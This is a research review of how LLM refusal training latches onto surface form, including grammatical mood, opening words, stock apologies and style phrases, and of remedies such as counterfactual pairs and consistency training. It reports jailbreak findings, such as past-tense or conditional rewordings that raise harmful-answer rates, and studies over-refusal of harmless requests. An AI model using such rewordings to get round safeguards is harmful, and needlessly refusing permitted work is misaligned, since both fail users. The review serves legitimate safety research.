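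They followed a reasoning model through reinforcement learning for safety. In the first 40 steps, its safety came to depend more on the chat template. Between steps 40 and 100, that dependence shrank while over-refusal kept rising, which they interpret as a shift towards relying on risky words. After that, the reward was close to its maximum and the updates became weak. This sequence fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, and they offer the argument about simple cues as an intuition. That argument also can't fully explain sensitivity to grammar, because "harmful and a command" is a more complicated rule than "harmful".

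### Commands in post-training data

Klerings and colleagues looked for an imbalance in the public post-training data of three model families. They used grammar software to check whether the last sentence of each English prompt was a command or a question. These were the shares of commands:

| Model family | Supervised fine-tuning | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo 3** | 87% | 81% | 84% |
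| **Apertus** | 59% | 81% | – |
| **Tulu 3** | 73% | 82% | 60% |

Between 96% and 97% of the sentences were in the active voice. The software identified commands and questions in the researchers' own test requests with almost no mistakes, but everyday prompts are messier. The count also leaves out conditionals, which drew the most harmful answers from all 16 models.

These shares are far higher than the third or less that Šekrst and Karlić found in real ChatGPT conversations, although they classified prompts differently.

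A high share of commands in the training data doesn't by itself link commands to refusal. In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, the safety data has a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest of the data, which is mostly commands. If the same is true of the harmful requests within the safety data, commands are associated with answering, and the simple model above would learn to refuse questions more readily. The real models refuse commands more readily instead. Klerings and colleagues think that the bias in the remaining data outweighs the balance in the safety data, but they don't explain why that bias would make models refuse commands. Counting commands and questions separately for harmful requests would help to settle whether commands are in fact associated with answering in these datasets.

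The count therefore shows only a correlation. Klerings and colleagues call it indicative, and their causal evidence comes from retraining a model with more varied grammar. They also tested versions of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 saved after each stage of post-training. The gap between grammatical forms was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages widened it for some forms and narrowed it for others.

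### Words and styles that predict the reply

A safety dataset for models that process both images and text contains a much clearer imbalance. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, found that one question word opened more than 80% of its harmless requests, while another opening word appeared only in harmful ones. They reworded requests to start with one word or the other, then tested a model called LLaVA 1.5 7B before and after fine-tuning on the dataset:

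| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests answered, original wording** | 64.3% | 0.2% |
| **Harmful requests answered, "harmless" opening word** | 74.4% | 24.7% |
| **Harmless requests refused, original wording** | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| **Harmless requests refused, "harmful" opening word** | 0.4% | 91.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the opening word had no effect on refusals of harmless requests, but afterwards it made the model refuse nearly all of them. Paraphrasing harmful requests without the "harmless" word had little effect. These results are strong evidence that the model learned the link between opening words and refusals from the dataset. The cleanest test would be to fine-tune a second model on the same requests, with the opening words balanced across harmful and harmless ones.

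Harmful requests contain a lot of harmless wording, and refusal can become tied to that too. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from the cabinet legally.

A version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything refused 4% of these harmless requests. After training on a mix of ordinary harmless examples and the harmful originals paired with refusals, it refused 71%. When the researchers reworded the harmless requests to be less like the originals, the rate fell to 45%.

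Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples in the training data with 248 that matched the wording of the harmful requests. Refusals of school-level maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, while harmful answers on one safety test rose from 1% to 8%. This experiment is causal evidence that the choice of harmless examples affects over-refusal. The two sets also differed in size, but one would not normally expect a smaller set to work better.

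Harmless training data can also tie a form to answering. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) studied phrases that set the style of a reply, such as a request for a list. In 32 of 36 models, harmful requests succeeded more often with such phrases. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the phrases that helped harmful requests succeed were more common in the instruction data. This is a correlation, and common phrases might work better for other reasons, such as being clearer.

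A controlled experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports a causal link. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, with a different style for each copy. Some instructions asked for a list, some for a poem, and some for no particular style. Harmful answers rose sharply when a harmful request had the same style as the training data, and rose further when more of the data had that style. Putting the style phrase at the start or the end made little difference.

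This makes the grammar counts harder to explain. If harmless examples in one style make a model more likely to answer harmful requests in that style, then training data that consists mostly of harmless commands should make it more likely to answer harmful commands. Yet models refuse harmful commands more reliably than harmful requests in other forms. The form of the requests that models learn to refuse probably matters more than the form of the training data as a whole.

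### Sentence patterns linked to subject areas

Models can also pick up links to whole sentence patterns. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, extracted such patterns by having software label each word with its part of speech, then looking for sequences of labels that occur often. "Where is Paris located?", for instance, becomes adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A pattern τ is linked to a subject area d if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

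P(τ | d) ≫ P(τ).

To test whether models learn these links, the researchers built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work. They gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. The wording was neutral, along the lines of "X has a fundamental association with Y", so that it wouldn't reveal the type of fact.

They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 and asked for facts in the usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject area. The table gives accuracy in the usual pattern first, then in the other one:

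| Wording | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As in training** | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| **Key words replaced by opposites** | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| **Random words, same parts of speech** | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| **Paraphrase with a different structure** | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the wording followed a pattern that the training data had paired with another subject area. The researchers had chosen which pattern went with which type of fact, so they could attribute the drop to the training data. Reversing the meaning of key words hardly affected accuracy as long as the pattern was the usual one.

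However, the models must have relied on some of the actual words as well as the sequence of parts of speech, because accuracy collapsed when random words filled the same pattern. The neutral wording also gave them little to go on besides the pattern and the name of the subject. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to rely on sentence patterns, but not that they would do so when a prompt states the request clearly.

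Shaib and colleagues found similar gaps in models they had not trained. They replaced the original instructions with synonyms and tested whether models could label the sentiment of a short text. OLMo 2 7B's accuracy fell from 85% in familiar patterns to 48% in others, and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36%.

These results are correlations. The researchers don't know whether OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the dataset, and they call that finding speculative. They also counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so part of the gap may exist because some patterns are easier.

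They also tested refusals by adding text to 1,000 harmful requests and giving them to OLMo 2 7B. The added text used a sentence pattern from a part of the training data without refusals. In one setting, this cut the refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%. When they replaced the words with synonyms but kept the pattern, the rate fell only to 36%, so most of that effect came from the exact words. Text based on another kind of training data raised the refusal rate in eight of ten settings. Added text can clearly change whether this model refuses, but the results are too mixed to attribute the change to sentence patterns.

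### The form of the refusal

Many refusals in training data open with nearly the same apology, and a model can learn to predict that apology from a single risky word. To predict a specific explanation, such as why counterfeiting is illegal, the model has to use more of the request's content.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether this difference affects over-refusal. They split refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the safety replies.

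These are the shares of requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, while the safe part of XSTest and OKTest contain harmless ones that look harmful:

| Safety replies in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement, then rationale** | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| **Statement only** | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
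| **Rationale, then statement** | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| **Rationale only** | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| **Rationale that names the requested action** | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

For one model, removing the opening statement raised the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered, from 39% to 71%. The other three models improved by 24 to 28 points. Harmful answers on MaliciousInstruct rose by up to 6 points, depending on the model. XSTest scoring counted evasive or partial answers as failures, so not all failures were outright refusals.

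Since only the replies differed, the statement must have caused the extra failures. Length doesn't explain them, because one-sentence rationales about as long as the statement also reduced over-refusal. The pattern held for models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and for up to 2,048 safety examples.

The effect appeared even without words of refusal. When Kim and Kim opened every rationale with "Thank you for asking!" instead, the model answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest requests. With 15 different refusal statements instead of one, it answered 55%. The repetition itself therefore seems to be part of the problem. A similar regularity can affect classifiers that judge whether replies are safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that one training set for such classifiers contained no refusals labelled harmful.

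To see which words in a request affected the start of the reply, Kim and Kim also blanked out one word's vector at a time and measured the change in entropy, or uncertainty, over the first token. They sorted the influential words by hand for 79 harmless XSTest requests. In the model trained on statements and rationales, the influential words were isolated risky words in 61% of cases and words that conveyed the request's meaning in 9%. In the model trained on rationales alone, they conveyed the meaning in 99% of cases.

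This contrast may exaggerate the difference in understanding. A stock apology starts the same way whatever the topic, but explanations and helpful answers often start with words about the topic, so their first token would depend more on the request's content even if both models judged harm equally well.

A further experiment tested the link to risky words directly. Kim and Kim chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained five versions of the model on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version, they added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 replies whose requests contained one chosen word. The other replies had only a rationale. They then tested each version on 50 harmless requests per word:

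| Word in the harmless request | Answered, statement tied to this word | Answered, average of the four other versions |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug** | 70% | 83% |
| **Kill** | 76% | 82.5% |
| **Money** | 36% | 42% |
| **Steal** | 52% | 65.5% |
| **Shoot** | 72% | 88.5% |

All five versions answered fewer harmless requests that contained their own word, although the differences for "kill" and "money" were only about three requests each. In one case, the effect also spread beyond the chosen word. The model trained only on rationales answered 60% of the requests about money, while all five versions with statements answered 42% or fewer.

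This is causal evidence that stock refusals can tie over-refusal to particular words. A similar experiment could test grammar by adding the statement only to refusals of harmful commands, then comparing how often the model refuses harmless commands and harmless questions.

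## Does more varied training data fix the problem?

If a model ties refusals to form because its training examples do, the obvious remedy is to change the examples. One way is label-preserving augmentation, which adds rewordings that call for the same response. For example, if the data contains "Tell me how to pick the lock on my own shed" with a helpful answer, trainers can add "How do I pick the lock on my own shed?" with the same answer. This teaches the model to ignore the difference between a command and a question.

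A counterfactual pair changes the meaning and keeps the form. "Tell me how to pick the lock on my neighbour's shed" has the same grammar and almost the same words as a request about the user's own shed, but it calls for a refusal, so the model can only tell the two apart by whose shed it is. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, note that rewordings make a model less sensitive to changes that don't matter, while counterfactual pairs make it more sensitive to changes that do.

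### Retraining with eight grammatical forms

Klerings and colleagues tested rewordings on Llama 3.1 8B. They started from the pretrained base model, which had no refusal training to undo, and fine-tuned three copies on a 10% sample of Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuning data. One copy got no safety examples, one got them phrased as commands, and one got them in a mixture of grammatical forms. They cut the share of safety examples from the original 10% to 1% because fine-tuning without a later preference stage tends to cause more over-refusal.

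The table shows how many of the 100 harmful JBB-Behaviors requests drew at least one harmful answer in ten tries:

| Form | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Command** | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| **Statement** | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| **Conditional** | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| **Nominalized** | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| **Question, present** | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| **Question, past** | 86 | 58 | 10 |
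| **Question, future** | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| **Question, passive** | 76 | 49 | 13 |

Training on varied grammar cut the success rate on conditionals from 85% to 8%, and on the nominalized form and the four kinds of question by 28 to 48 points. The model kept its general ability. Its MMLU score was 0.9 points lower than the commands-only copy's, and its scores for following instructions, common sense and school maths were 0.4 to 2.7 points higher.

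Since the copies differed only in their safety examples, this is good causal evidence that the form of those examples affects refusal. But some of the model's sensitivity to grammar came from elsewhere, perhaps from the ordinary fine-tuning examples or from pretraining. The copy with no safety examples already answered 90 conditionals and only 38 commands, a gap of 52 points. Safety examples phrased only as commands widened the gap to 85 points by eliminating harmful answers to commands while hardly changing the answers to conditionals.

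The test also favoured the varied-grammar copy. Its training examples used the same eight forms as the test, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote both sets of rewordings. The copy may have learned to refuse harmful requests in these forms, or even in Llama's style, without becoming less sensitive to grammar in general.

### Why commands became the weak point

Harmful answers to plain commands rose from 0% to 23%. The command is now the worst form, so the worst-case rate of harmful answers fell from 85% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues give the new worst case as 8%, but that is the rate for the form that used to be worst. Their usual measure subtracts the rate for the command from the rate for the worst other form. For this copy, it would be 13 − 23 = −10 points, which would hide the new weakness.

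The paper gives two likely reasons for the rise. Most of the ordinary fine-tuning examples are still commands that the model should carry out, so it has a strong incentive to obey commands. The varied set also contains fewer harmful commands than the original. The paper adds that the effect might weaken with more data, since the experiment used only a tenth of the full set.

The ordinary examples can't be the whole explanation, because the commands-only copy learned from the same ones and gave no harmful answers to commands. What changed was how common commands were among the harmful examples. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. If a model knew only that a request was a command, the odds that it should refuse would be

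odds(refuse | command) = odds(refuse) × P(command | harmful) / P(command | harmless).

About 73% of the prompts in Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuning data are commands. If the share is similar among the harmless prompts, the last ratio is about 1.4 (1/0.73) for the commands-only copy, so a command is slight evidence for refusing. If the varied set divides its harmful requests evenly among the eight forms, the ratio falls to about 0.17 (0.125/0.73), and a command becomes strong evidence for answering.

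This suggests that trainers could give each form the same share of the harmful requests as of the harmless ones, rather than giving every form an equal share of the harmful requests. The ratio of the two shares would then be 1 for every form, so form would carry no information about the right response.

An even mixture of forms can also cause the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. If conditionals make up 12.5% of the harmful examples but only 1% of the harmless ones, they are 12.5 times as common among the harmful examples, and the model could learn to refuse conditionals regardless of their content. The four ability tests would miss this because they don't include harmless requests that look harmful. Testing the retrained copies on the harmless JBB-Behaviors requests in all eight forms would reveal it.

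### An earlier repair of the past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) first drew attention to the past-tense weakness and also tried to repair it. Rewording requests as past-tense questions raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, with 20 rewordings tried for each request. The models tested are now well out of date, but the repair shows what happens when trainers add a single form to the training data.

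They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each with the same one-sentence refusal, and tested it on 50 other harmful requests. The number of refusals stayed fixed while the number of ordinary conversations ranged from about 900 to 19,000:

| Share of refusals in the training data | Harmful past-tense requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
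| **No fine-tuning** | 74% | 3% |
| **2%** | 24% | 6% |
| **5%** | 0% | 22% |
| **10%** | 2% | 32% |
| **30%** | 0% | 61% |

The repair also worked on requests the model had not seen, so it hadn't just memorized the 50 it was trained on. But raising the share of refusals above 5% made the model no safer and caused many more needless refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that the 2% mixture compares well with Llama 3 8B, which answered 27% of the harmful past-tense requests and refused 19% of the harmless ones.

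The stock refusal may have added to the over-refusal, since Kim and Kim found that such statements tie refusals to isolated risky words. The harmless test requests came from JBB-Behaviors, which phrases everything as a command, so the over-refusal figures can't show whether the model had started to refuse harmless questions about history, the kind of request this training was most likely to affect.

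### What counterfactual pairs teach

Training on rewordings teaches a model which differences to ignore, but trainers have to think of each difference first. Counterfactual pairs can stop a model from relying on a spurious feature even if nobody has identified it. Joshi and He show how with a simple linear model.

Let y be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, with equal probability. Each request has features xᵢ, and each feature has mean yμᵢ plus random noise with variance 1. Suppose there are two meaningful features, the action (x₁) and its target (x₂), and one spurious feature, the grammatical form (x₃), all with μᵢ = 1. The model predicts y from w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and chooses the weights that minimize the squared error. The solution is

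w = μ / (1 + |μ|²) = (¼, ¼, ¼),

because |μ|² = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. In this data, form predicts harm exactly as well as the action and the target do, so the model gives all three the same weight.

Suppose we now add a counterfactual copy of every request. An ideal edit flips the label and changes both meaningful features to values typical of the other class, but leaves the form unchanged. Each form then appears equally often with both labels, so the average of x₃y becomes zero and the weights become (⅓, ⅓, 0). The model ignores form even though no one told the editors that form was the problem.

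The trouble starts when editors change only the action. The target then stays the same while the label flips, so it looks just as uninformative as the form. The weights become (½, 0, 0), and the model ignores a feature that matters. The sign of the score gives the predicted class, so one can work out each model's accuracy when form predicts harm as it did in the original data, when it says nothing about harm, and when the relationship is reversed:

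| Training data | Weights | Form as in the original data | Form uninformative | Form reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No edits** | ¼, ¼, ¼ | 96% | 88% | 72% |
| **Action and target edited** | ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| **Only the action edited** | ½, 0, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Complete edits slightly lower accuracy on familiar data but protect the model from changes in form. Partial edits help only when form is misleading, and they hurt when it is uninformative. On requests whose harm shows only in the target, the model would reach 76% accuracy with complete edits but only chance accuracy with partial ones.

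### How far real edits cover the meaning

Joshi and He found the same problem with real sentences. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used 700 original examples and 700 edited versions with different labels. When every edit inserted words, the model's accuracy was 79.3% on new examples edited the same way, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on 1,400 unedited examples. But on examples where a negation changed the answer, its accuracy was only 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on unedited examples.

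Variety helped more than quantity. With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on a different dataset rose as the edits became more varied. With more edits of the same sort, the advantage over unedited data disappeared at around 2,000 examples. The harm was smaller when edits made up only a tenth of 7,000 examples. The model trained on insertions then did as well on negations as the one trained without edits. In practice, trainers would probably also mix refusal pairs into a much larger dataset, so the losses might be closer to this case.

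Edits can introduce new shortcuts. People editing the data often created a contradiction by adding a word such as "not", which made negation a stronger cue for contradiction than in the original data. On two tests where negation did not mean contradiction, accuracy fell by about eight points. Refusal data could have a similar flaw if people made most harmful requests harmless by adding "my own". The model might then answer any request that contained those words.

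Looser edits are one way to get more variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews with the opposite opinion, keeping the main topics but not the sentence structure. Adding these rewrites to a sentiment classifier's training data worked better than adding minimal edits from either of two automatic methods on almost every test, including tests on product reviews and social media posts. For refusals, though, loose edits may change a request's form along with its meaning. If they tend to change the form in the same direction, they create the correlation between form and meaning that trainers want to remove.

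### Both kinds of data in a reward model

The closest thing to a complete method is Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. It is meant for reward models, which score replies during training. Crome is meant to make them judge the qualities that make a reply good, such as accuracy and relevance, and ignore superficial ones, such as length and formatting.

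A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question. It then rewrites a reply to make one of them better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. These are the causal pairs. To make a neutral pair, the researchers take two replies and attach both to an unrelated question. Neither reply is now any use, however long or well formatted it is, so the reward model learns to score them equally. With r for the score of a reply, the loss is

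L = −Σ log σ(r_better − r_worse) − ½ Σ [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)],

where the first sum covers ordinary preferences and causal pairs, and the second covers neutral pairs. If two neutral replies get the same score, their loss is 0.69, the lowest possible value. If their scores differ by 2, it is 1.13. The researchers never have to list the superficial features.

RewardBench tests whether reward models give the better of two replies a higher score. With Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, Crome raised accuracy on this test from 81.2% to 87.8% overall, and from 77.5% to 87.1% on the safety questions. An earlier method that also added artificial pairs reached 82.5% overall but only 74.7% on safety. On reWordBench, which changes the test items without changing their meaning, Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change.

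Both kinds of data contributed, and every version with neutral pairs did better than a version with causal pairs alone. Srivastava and colleagues also tried simple paraphrases as neutral pairs, but they warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which teaches the reward model to ignore a difference that matters.

They then used the reward models to pick the best of several replies to each prompt. With Crome, fewer of the chosen replies to harmful prompts were harmful, while refusals of harmless prompts stayed at a similar level. This suggests that Crome helped the reward models tell harmful replies from harmless ones, rather than merely making them favour refusals.

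A theoretical result supports the idea that trainers don't need to know the superficial features. Part of the error in the learned weights grows with

√(log(k + ℓ) / m),

where k is the number of qualities that matter, ℓ the number of superficial features and m the number of causal pairs. With k = 10, going from 100 superficial features to 10,000 increases this term by only about 40%. But the proof assumes perfect edits that change one quality and hold the others fixed, and that superficial features are never a consequence of the qualities that matter. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that real edits only approximate this. A more detailed reply is usually also longer, for example.

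Crome is better evidence for the general approach than for a cure for grammatical sensitivity. It trains a reward model to ignore superficial features of replies, whereas the problem with refusals is mostly the form of requests. The experiments also used the reward model to select replies, not to train a chat model.

### Counterfactual pairs in refusal training

There is little direct evidence on counterfactual pairs in refusal training. The closest experiment, in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Training without enough harmless examples made the model refuse many safe requests too. In one version, refusals of manipulative requests rose from 9% to 85%, but refusals of the safe XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

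To sharpen the boundary, the researchers generated harmless counterparts to the harmful training requests and added about 5,000 of them. For these, the loss penalized any departure from the original model's behaviour. They then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs:

| Test requests | Refused without the counterparts | Refused with them |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| **Harmless** | 32.9% | 4.2% |

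The model made about seven fewer needless refusals for each additional harmful request it failed to refuse. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. It may be acceptable for political persuasion, but it would not be for weapons. The experiment covered only one topic and one model, and it can't separate the effect of close pairing from the effect of having more harmless requests about politics. It also did not vary the grammar, so it tested responsiveness but not invariance.

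The experiment by Xue and colleagues with 248 harmless requests matched to harmful ones supports the same conclusion, since over-refusal fell sharply while harmful answers rose a little. Lu and colleagues used prompts that were less closely matched. Before refusal training, they pushed the model's internal representations of 250 safe XSTest prompts away from those of 500 harmful prompts from another dataset, so that learning to refuse harmful prompts would have less effect on how the model handled safe ones. They report less over-refusal with little loss of safety.

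However, the two groups came from different sources, and the XSTest prompts are all questions, so the model could have learned to separate the groups partly by style. Matched pairs would prevent this. XSTest was also one of the five over-refusal tests, so only the other four can measure performance on new prompts.

Matched pairs are more common in the training of separate classifiers that screen requests before a chat model receives them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one such classifier, from the company Astroware AI. For each narrow type of harm, its developers generated harmless requests with the same topic and risky vocabulary as the harmful ones. They gave both members of a pair a similar style, and included all 46 languages among both harmful and harmless requests so that a request's language wouldn't predict its label. The retraining experiment on grammar lacked this kind of matching.

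Averaged over seven tests, the smaller classifier wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. These figures reflect the whole system, including its 1.23 million training examples, so we can't tell from them how much the pairs contributed.

Making enough pairs of harmful and harmless requests should not be the main obstacle. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) built such pairs automatically to study refusal inside models. A language model split each harmful instruction into a sentence frame, an action and an object, then filled the same frame with a harmless action and object. Trainers could use these pairs too, since both requests in a pair have almost the same sentence structure. They would still need to put harmful and harmless versions into many different frames, or the model would learn to tell them apart only in the usual frames.

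### Can any dataset cover every form?

Klerings and colleagues regard their retraining mainly as a test of the cause, not a complete solution. They argue that every dataset has some bias, so expecting one to remove every spurious cue is unrealistic. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise say that trainers can't add every possible rewording to the training data.

Eight grammatical forms, five tones, ten languages and four layouts make 1,600 combinations for each request. Trainers don't need all of them if the model learns to ignore each property separately, because the training data then only has to include each of the 27 individual options. But if the model learns narrow combinations, such as "harmful, formal and a command", any combination missing from the data could be a weakness.

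The retraining results fall between these extremes. Training on safety examples phrased only as commands cut harmful answers to requests in the seven other forms from 70% to 47% on average, a drop of about a third. Training on more forms might carry over better, as more varied edits did for Joshi and He. A direct test would be to train on seven forms and test on the eighth, repeating this for each form. One training run took Klerings and colleagues about five hours on two graphics processors, so all eight runs would take about 40 hours on the same machine.

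More automation would cover more variations, but not all of them. Software can generate new tones, languages or ways of splitting the same text into tokens, but someone still has to choose what to vary. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for patterns that hold across several training environments, also needs the misleading pattern to change between those environments.

The objection matters most for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can keep trying new forms until one works. It is weaker for ordinary users, who mostly phrase requests in a limited number of common ways. Trainers can identify these by counting phrasings in real conversations, then include them in both harmful and harmless examples. A dataset can therefore prevent most of the inconsistent refusals ordinary users would meet without covering every possible form.

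## Can a model be trained to answer alike across rewordings?

Adding rewordings to the training data works only if someone supplies the right reply to each one. Consistency training takes that reply from the model itself. If a model refuses a harmful request in its plain form but answers it in another form, trainers can use the refusal as the target for both. They need only pairs of prompts that should get the same response.

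The clean prompt, x, is one the model already handles well, and the changed prompt, x̃, is a reworded version of it. Trainers keep a frozen copy of the original model and train the model to respond to x̃ as the frozen copy responds to x.

### Matching words, activations or probabilities

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the words of the reply. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced it to stop hints in a question from swaying a model's reasoning. The frozen copy writes a reply y to the clean prompt, and fine-tuning teaches the model to give the same reply to the changed prompt:

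L_BCT = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x̃, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where θ marks the model in training. This is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning. Applied to grammar, BCT would amount to label-preserving augmentation in which nobody has to write the replies.

Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the residual stream while the model reads the prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, define its loss as

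L_ACT = average over t and l of ‖h_θ(x̃, t, l) − h₀(x, t, l)‖²,

where h(x, t, l) is the vector at position t and layer l, and 0 marks the frozen copy. The positions in the two prompts have to correspond, so Irpan and colleagues used only the run of tokens that both prompts have at the end. When they tried to match every position, training became unstable. A command and a conditional may have nothing in common at the end except the template markers. That might still be enough, since refusals depended heavily on those markers in the models that Leong and colleagues tested.

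BCT and ACT both fix their targets before training starts. In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), which Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) introduced in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, the current model writes its own reply to the changed prompt. The frozen copy then gives the probability of each token in that reply, as if it had been replying to the clean prompt. The difference at token t is

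δₜ = log p_θ(yₜ | x̃, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The average of δₜ over the tokens that the current model might write is the KL divergence of that model's distribution from the frozen copy's. Researchers call this the reverse KL, and training reduces it.

Suppose a reply to a harmful request can start only with "Sure", which opens an answer, or "I", which opens a refusal. With invented probabilities:

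| | "Sure" | "I" |
|---|---|---|
| **Model in training, changed prompt** | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **Frozen copy, clean prompt** | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| **δ** | log(0.60/0.02) = 3.40 | log(0.40/0.98) = −0.90 |

If the model writes "Sure", the large positive δ makes that token less likely in future, and if it writes "I", the negative δ makes that token more likely. The average δ is 0.60 × 3.40 − 0.40 × 0.90 = 1.68, and it reaches zero when the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02 too.

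With a refusal as its target, BCT would have a loss of −log 0.40 = 0.92 on "I" and no term for what should follow "Sure". OPCT keeps comparing the model with its frozen copy after "Sure", which could teach the model to switch to a refusal, but only if the frozen copy would do so at that point. If the copy's alignment is shallow, it may continue the answer just as readily as the model, and δ will be close to zero for the rest of the reply. Recovery examples avoid this problem because trainers supply the refusal.

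Another solution, *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026), can give the frozen copy an extra instruction saying that the request is harmful and that it must refuse. The model in training never sees this instruction. The method also compares the probabilities of all the frozen copy's most likely tokens, not only the token the model happened to write. In the example above, this comparison gives 1.68 every time instead of 3.40 or −0.90. Models trained this way turned back from forced harmful openings more often than models from an earlier method that trains on fixed refusals. They also resisted attacks better, but still refused some harmless requests.

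### Tests on Gemma and Gemini

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations could help. They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, Gemma 2 2B avoided that answer 49% of the time. When the researchers replaced the model's activations at every layer and prompt position with those from the same question without the suggestion, it avoided the wrong answer 86% of the time. Replacing the activations at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

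Training with ACT brought the same model to 64%, a gain about two fifths as large as the one from replacing the activations directly. A smaller gain is expected, because ACT matches only the end of the prompt.

For refusals, they took harmful requests from HarmBench and put each into other framings, for example by surrounding it with unrelated text. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean request and answered the changed one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The tests used other harmful requests, in both familiar and new framings. The table gives the share of harmful requests answered on one test set, ClearHarm, and the share of harmless requests refused on a set written in a similar style to disguised harmful ones:

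| Model | Harmful answered: before | ACT | BCT | Harmless refused: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 54% | 17% | 2% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 71% | 14% | 4% | 7% | 5% | 10% |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 89% | 72% | 34% | 2% | 0% | 8% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 76% | 56% | 11% | 3% | 0% | 11% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 68% | 52% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 27% |

BCT nearly eliminated harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it also raised the model's refusals of these harmless requests from 2% to 27%. ACT had a much smaller effect on both harmful answers and refusals. Gemini's refusals of safe XSTest prompts also rose, from 10% to 19% with ACT and to 22% with BCT. The harmless sets contained only 105 and 86 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the rise from 2% to 27% is far too large for that.

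The training pairs may explain this rise. Every changed prompt was harmful and every target was a refusal, so a model could reach a low loss by refusing anything in one of these framings. Harmless pairs would discourage that by training the model to give a harmless request in a suspicious framing the same helpful answer it gives the plain version. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would reduce over-refusal, but they left them out to compare the methods on their own. They also note that some other training settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

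### Why matching the output worked better for refusals

ACT is less effective when a change adds text to the end of a request, because few of the final tokens then match. Irpan and colleagues found that it still helped. Its loss also weights every direction in the residual stream equally, whereas refusal depends on a few of them. If the refusal direction accounts for 1% of the squared distance between two vectors, training could remove 99% of the loss without affecting refusals. BCT avoids this problem because its loss depends directly on the probability of the refusal's words.

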